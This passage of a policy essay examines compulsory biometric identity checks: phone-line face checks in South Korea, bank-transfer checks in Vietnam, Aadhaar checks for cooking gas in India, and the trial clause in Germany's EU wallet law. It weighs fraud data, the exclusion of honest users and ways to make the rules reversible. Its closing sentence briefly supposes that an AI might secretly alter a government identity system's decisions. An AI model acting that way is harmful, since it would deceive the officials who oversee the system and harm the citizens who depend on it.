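| Vietnam: face checks for bank transfers | Payment fraud | Go to a branch | Central bank widened the rule in January 2025 |
| India: Aadhaar check for subsidised cooking gas | Diverted gas and duplicate connections | Buy gas at the market price | In force since 1 October 2026 |
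| Germany: trial clause in the wallet law | Introducing the EU wallet on time | Use existing identity documents | Upper house approved the law on 20 November 2026 |

AI isn't the main official reason for any of these rules. South Korea comes closest, because its authorities say forgers have become too good for ordinary document checks.

### New phone lines in South Korea

In December 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT began a trial that compares the faces of people opening a phone line with the photos on their identity documents. The ministry wanted to stop criminals from using other people's identities to get "burner phones" for phishing calls. According to The Korea Herald's *New phone sign-ups face tougher ID checks*, voice phishing cost South Koreans 1.3 trillion won ($848 million) in 2025.

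As Yoon (2026) explains in *Getting a mobile plan in Korea*, banking apps, delivery platforms and government websites often use a mobile number to verify identity. If the face check at a phone shop wrongly rejects a customer, she may therefore be unable to use these services, even though they did not check her face themselves.

The ministry originally planned to make the face check mandatory. A human rights watchdog objected that the plan had no clear legal basis, and carriers asked for at least three more months to prepare alternatives, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea extends biometric authentication for phone-line activation*. The ministry extended the trial to the end of June. The Korea Times' *Mobile phone activation rules tighten Monday with facial recognition option* (2026) reports that the ministry then made the face check optional after the data protection and human rights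 commissions raised concerns.

Since 6 July, a customer who opens a line or switches carriers can choose between the face check, the government's mobile ID app and a resident registration certificate issued that day. The ministry says that nobody stores the original facial images and that a government security agency found no major vulnerabilities.

The ministry had promised to clarify the legal basis by October, but the cabinet approved the necessary decree only on 1 December, about a year after the trial began. OhmyNews (2026), a Korean news site, reports that the decree also lets customers combine two private methods, such as a text code and a credit-card check, after a three-month preparation period. The decree allows the government to suspend a carrier or cancel its registration after 30 fraudulent contracts in six months, if the carrier acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The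 authorities had already begun proceedings to suspend four small carriers.

The check was introduced before its safeguards were ready, as Jain and colleagues feared, but public bodies narrowed it before it became compulsory nationwide. Making the face check optional also makes errors easier to correct, provided shops offer the alternatives properly. Newsway (2026) found that shops were giving customers different instructions when the rules took effect.

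The evidence on fraud is less encouraging. Newspim (2026), a Korean news agency, published police figures that a member of parliament had obtained.

| Burner phones that police detected | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In individuals' names | 97,367 | 17,408 | 10,985 |
| In companies' names | 32 | 2,895 | 6,243 |

Burner phones in individuals' names fell by 82 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but the trial began only in December 2025. If police kept finding phones at the same rate for the rest of 2026, the year's total for individuals would be about 16,500, only 5 per cent lower than in 2025. The total for companies would more than triple to about 9,400, and the combined total would rise by 27 per cent. This suggests that criminals moved from stolen personal identities to company accounts. It doesn't prove that the face check failed, because the figures depend on how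 hard police looked, and the full rules applied for less than two of the eight months.

Nobody seems to have published how many honest customers failed the checks. During the trial, the software made errors when the lighting or camera angle was poor, and customers waited longer. In July, the system could not yet process foreign residents' registration cards. Until it could, the government limited these residents to one line each unless they explained why they needed more.

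On 20 November, carriers began blocking new lines in a customer's name unless the customer opts out. Like India's biometric lock, the block works no matter how good a thief's deepfake is, and it is easy to reverse. The main risk is that a thief persuades a call centre to lift it.

### Bank transfers in Vietnam

In July 2024, Vietnam's central bank began requiring a face check for online transfers of more than 10 million dong (about $400), and for smaller ones once a customer had sent 20 million dong in a day. A threshold like this limits the harm when the software wrongly rejects a customer, who can still make small payments for things like groceries.

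In January 2025 the central bank went further and stopped online transfers by customers whose biometrics had never been checked. They could still use a branch, but that is a poor substitute for people who live far from one. The original threshold therefore protected people from exclusion only temporarily.

The face check should help when a criminal has taken over somebody's phone but, as in Singapore, not when the victim makes the transfer herself.

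### Cooking gas in India

India's Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas now requires households to complete an Aadhaar biometric check before buying subsidised cooking gas. The ministry wants to stop businesses from using cheap household cylinders and to remove duplicate connections, problems that have little to do with deepfakes.

The ministry did not rush to require Aadhaar biometric authentication for the LPG subsidy. State oil companies had been asking customers to authenticate since October 2023. Singh (2026) reports in *Govt mandates Aadhaar biometric authentication for LPG subsidy from Oct 1* that the ministry moved its first deadline of 30 June 2026 seven times before settling on 1 October. By 19 September, 274.3 million customers, or 89.9 per cent, had complied.

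That leaves about 31 million who had not completed the check. Some of their connections must be the duplicates that the ministry wants to remove, and others belong to families who couldn't or wouldn't complete it. The published figure combines the two groups, so it can't show how much fraud the rule prevents or how many eligible families lose the subsidy.

Suppose Asha's fingerprints have worn away and her face no longer matches the photo in the register. The delivery man can try the check at her door, and staff can try it at the gas showroom, but both use the same register. If every attempt fails, she can still get gas, but she has to record her choice through a website, an app, a WhatsApp chatbot, a telephone menu or a similar channel, then pay the market price for a 5 kg or 10 kg cylinder, if one is available locally.

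The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees per 14.2 kg cylinder in September, but 721 rupees in June, almost half of Ghisi Devi's monthly pension. So Asha has an alternative, but it makes her pay more because of the system's mistake. A fairer alternative would let an official confirm her identity from papers and neighbours' statements, then restore the subsidised price. If this review took 15 minutes for each of the 31 million customers, it would require about 4,300 officials working full-time for a year. The government could reduce that number by first removing obvious duplicates.

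The rule is more lenient for one group of poor households. Members of the Ujjwala scheme, which gives gas connections to poor families, must authenticate every year or their subsidy of 300 rupees per cylinder stops after the seventh refill. According to The Tribune's *LPG Aadhaar e-KYC* (2026), they receive the withheld money if they authenticate before the financial year ends. Households that can never authenticate still lose the subsidy on later refills.

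In late November, India.com's *LPG gas cylinder rules December 2026* (2026) reported no new rules that month and said that customers who had not authenticated would not automatically lose their connection.

### The trial clause in Germany's wallet law

The pressure behind Germany's law came mainly from the EU's deadline rather than from fraud. According to the Bundestag's *Rechtliche Voraussetzungen für die EUDI-Wallet* (2026), the government aims to introduce the wallet on time and make electronic business and public services easier to use.

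In August, critics warned that a disputed clause allowing experiments would let the digital ministry approve new ways of verifying identity without a parliamentary vote, Biometric Update reported. They feared the return of VideoIdent, in which an agent inspects a customer's face and identity card over a video call. Germany's digital health services had phased it out over security concerns. Its return would make identity checks vulnerable to deepfakes again, a weakness the wallet is supposed to remove.

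Objections also came from outside the opposition. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, pointed out that the clause in an early draft allowed exceptions to companies' roles as well as to technical rules. The city-state of Hamburg asked the government to consider specifying the permitted identification methods, minimum data quality and liability in the law or an ordinance.

The Bundestag passed the law on 15 October, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it unanimously on 20 November. The final law kept the clause. *Digitale ID ab 2. Januar*, published by F-News, a small site critical of the project, reports that the ministry can depart from the law for up to two years, including the rules on payment services and on identity checks to prevent money laundering, by publishing a notice in the federal gazette. Parliament added only a requirement that the ministry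 first inform parliament's digital committee.

The critics' fear remains a prediction, and EU law limits what the ministry can do. A German notice cannot override the EU's requirement to establish wallet users' identities at assurance level "high", so a weak video check should not lead to a valid wallet identity. The ministry has more room where the EU rules leave details to member states.

There is also a reasonable argument for letting a ministry act quickly, especially to withdraw a method, because one that was safe last year may be easy to deceive today. A safer clause would let the ministry suspend a method at once but require a vote in parliament, or at least an ordinance with the Bundesrat's consent, to add one. The Bundesrat asked for such an ordinance on the related question of how the state should provide the wallet, but the government refused because of the extra bureaucracy.

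Parliament narrowed another part of the law by letting users keep their biometric photo out of the wallet. Netzpolitik's *Schwuppdiwupp, die digitale Brieftasche kommt* (2026) reports that two other safeguards, zero-knowledge proofs and pseudonymous logins, will come only after the launch. A non-binding resolution calls on the government to supply the pseudonyms as soon as possible but sets no date. A junior minister said that the European Commission had not yet provided all the specifications. In September, one critic estimated that 40 per cent of the standards for European wallets were not ready, according to Biometric Update.

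Whether the wallet stays voluntary depends on what else banks and offices accept. EU law forbids them from disadvantaging people who decline it, but the alternative they offer might be another app. F-News' *Bundestag beschließt digitale ID* argues that the choice is real only while offices and basic services remain accessible without a smartphone. Anyone can check this by visiting a branch.

### The cost of waiting

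Fraud victims lose money when a government delays a check that works. South Koreans lost about 108 billion won a month to voice phishing in 2025. If the new checks prevented a tenth of that, the three extra months that carriers requested would cost victims about 33 billion won, or $21 million. The tenth is an assumption, because nobody has shown how much the checks prevent, if anything.

Delay also leaves companies to set their own rules. A website with too many bots may demand a selfie and a passport scan from everybody, or choose a scheme such as World ID, without consulting anyone. In South Korea, two public commissions reviewed the government's plan and got it changed, but regulators usually examine private schemes only after they have started collecting data, as happened with World. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the private sector is already building identity tools that may not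 suit democratic needs. They ask governments to speed up research so that better tools are ready to adopt in a crisis.

These are good reasons to act early, but not to choose the measures that are hardest to undo. Governments can quickly introduce transfer limits, closer payment monitoring and default blocks on new phone lines, and withdraw them if they don't work. In the meantime, they can test a more permanent check with volunteers. South Korea's trial exposed problems with lighting and long waits that a longer debate would probably have missed.

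### Making compulsory checks reversible

Expiry dates force a government to justify a rule again. They work best if the law specifies in advance the evidence needed for renewal, such as how many frauds the check stopped and how many genuine people it rejected. Germany's two-year limit on experiments is a start, but it doesn't settle what happens to identities people obtained during one. If a trial method turns out to be weak, impostors could keep their accounts after the trial ends. Banks and issuers should therefore record which method they used for each person, so that they can recheck only the people verified by a weak method.

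The data need an expiry date too. After the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, the Taliban gained access to biometric systems that foreign governments had built. Jain and colleagues report that one system held records on at least 2.5 million people, and cite evidence that the Taliban used such data to find opponents. Repealing the rules under which the data were collected could not have undone that. South Korea could abolish its face check and leave little data behind, if its carriers really delete each face after matching it. India could also drop the gas rule, but the Aadhaar register would remain.

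*Paper and in-person alternatives* help people whom the software rejects, and they keep other forms of proof in use. But impostors will also choose the easiest route, so if a forged certificate is enough to open a phone line, they can avoid the face check. The alternative should therefore be hard for impostors to use without burdening honest people. An appointment with a trained official does this fairly well, because an impostor can't use a deepfake in person and risks arrest. Officials should also be able to visit people who can't travel, like Ghisi Devi.

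*Certification before compulsion* would stop a government from requiring a system that no independent body has examined. The EU follows this principle only partly, since the wallet is voluntary for citizens but some states may launch it uncertified. Certification also does little to detect exclusion. Governments need a public trial as well, because a laboratory can measure how many fakes a liveness check accepts but is less likely to discover that phone shops are badly lit or that foreigners' cards don't work.

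Rehearsals test whether a country can manage without the central system. Estonia had to suspend its flawed identity cards in 2017, when most services could no longer fall back on face-to-face checks. An annual exercise would have revealed this problem beforehand. A pension office that normally checks 2,000 people a day might find that its six clerks can check only 288 by hand, at ten minutes each. It could then train more staff, or decide to pay everyone on last month's list during an emergency and recover any wrong payments later.

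The exercise should include the officials who run the identity system, who need a way to log in and restore its records if their own credentials stop working. Rehearsals cost money every year and seem wasteful when nothing goes wrong, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cancel them. But they address the last of the four steps more directly than the other remedies. A government that knows it can pay pensions for a month without the central system can switch it off on a well-founded suspicion, without waiting for proof that an intruder or an AI is altering its decisions.
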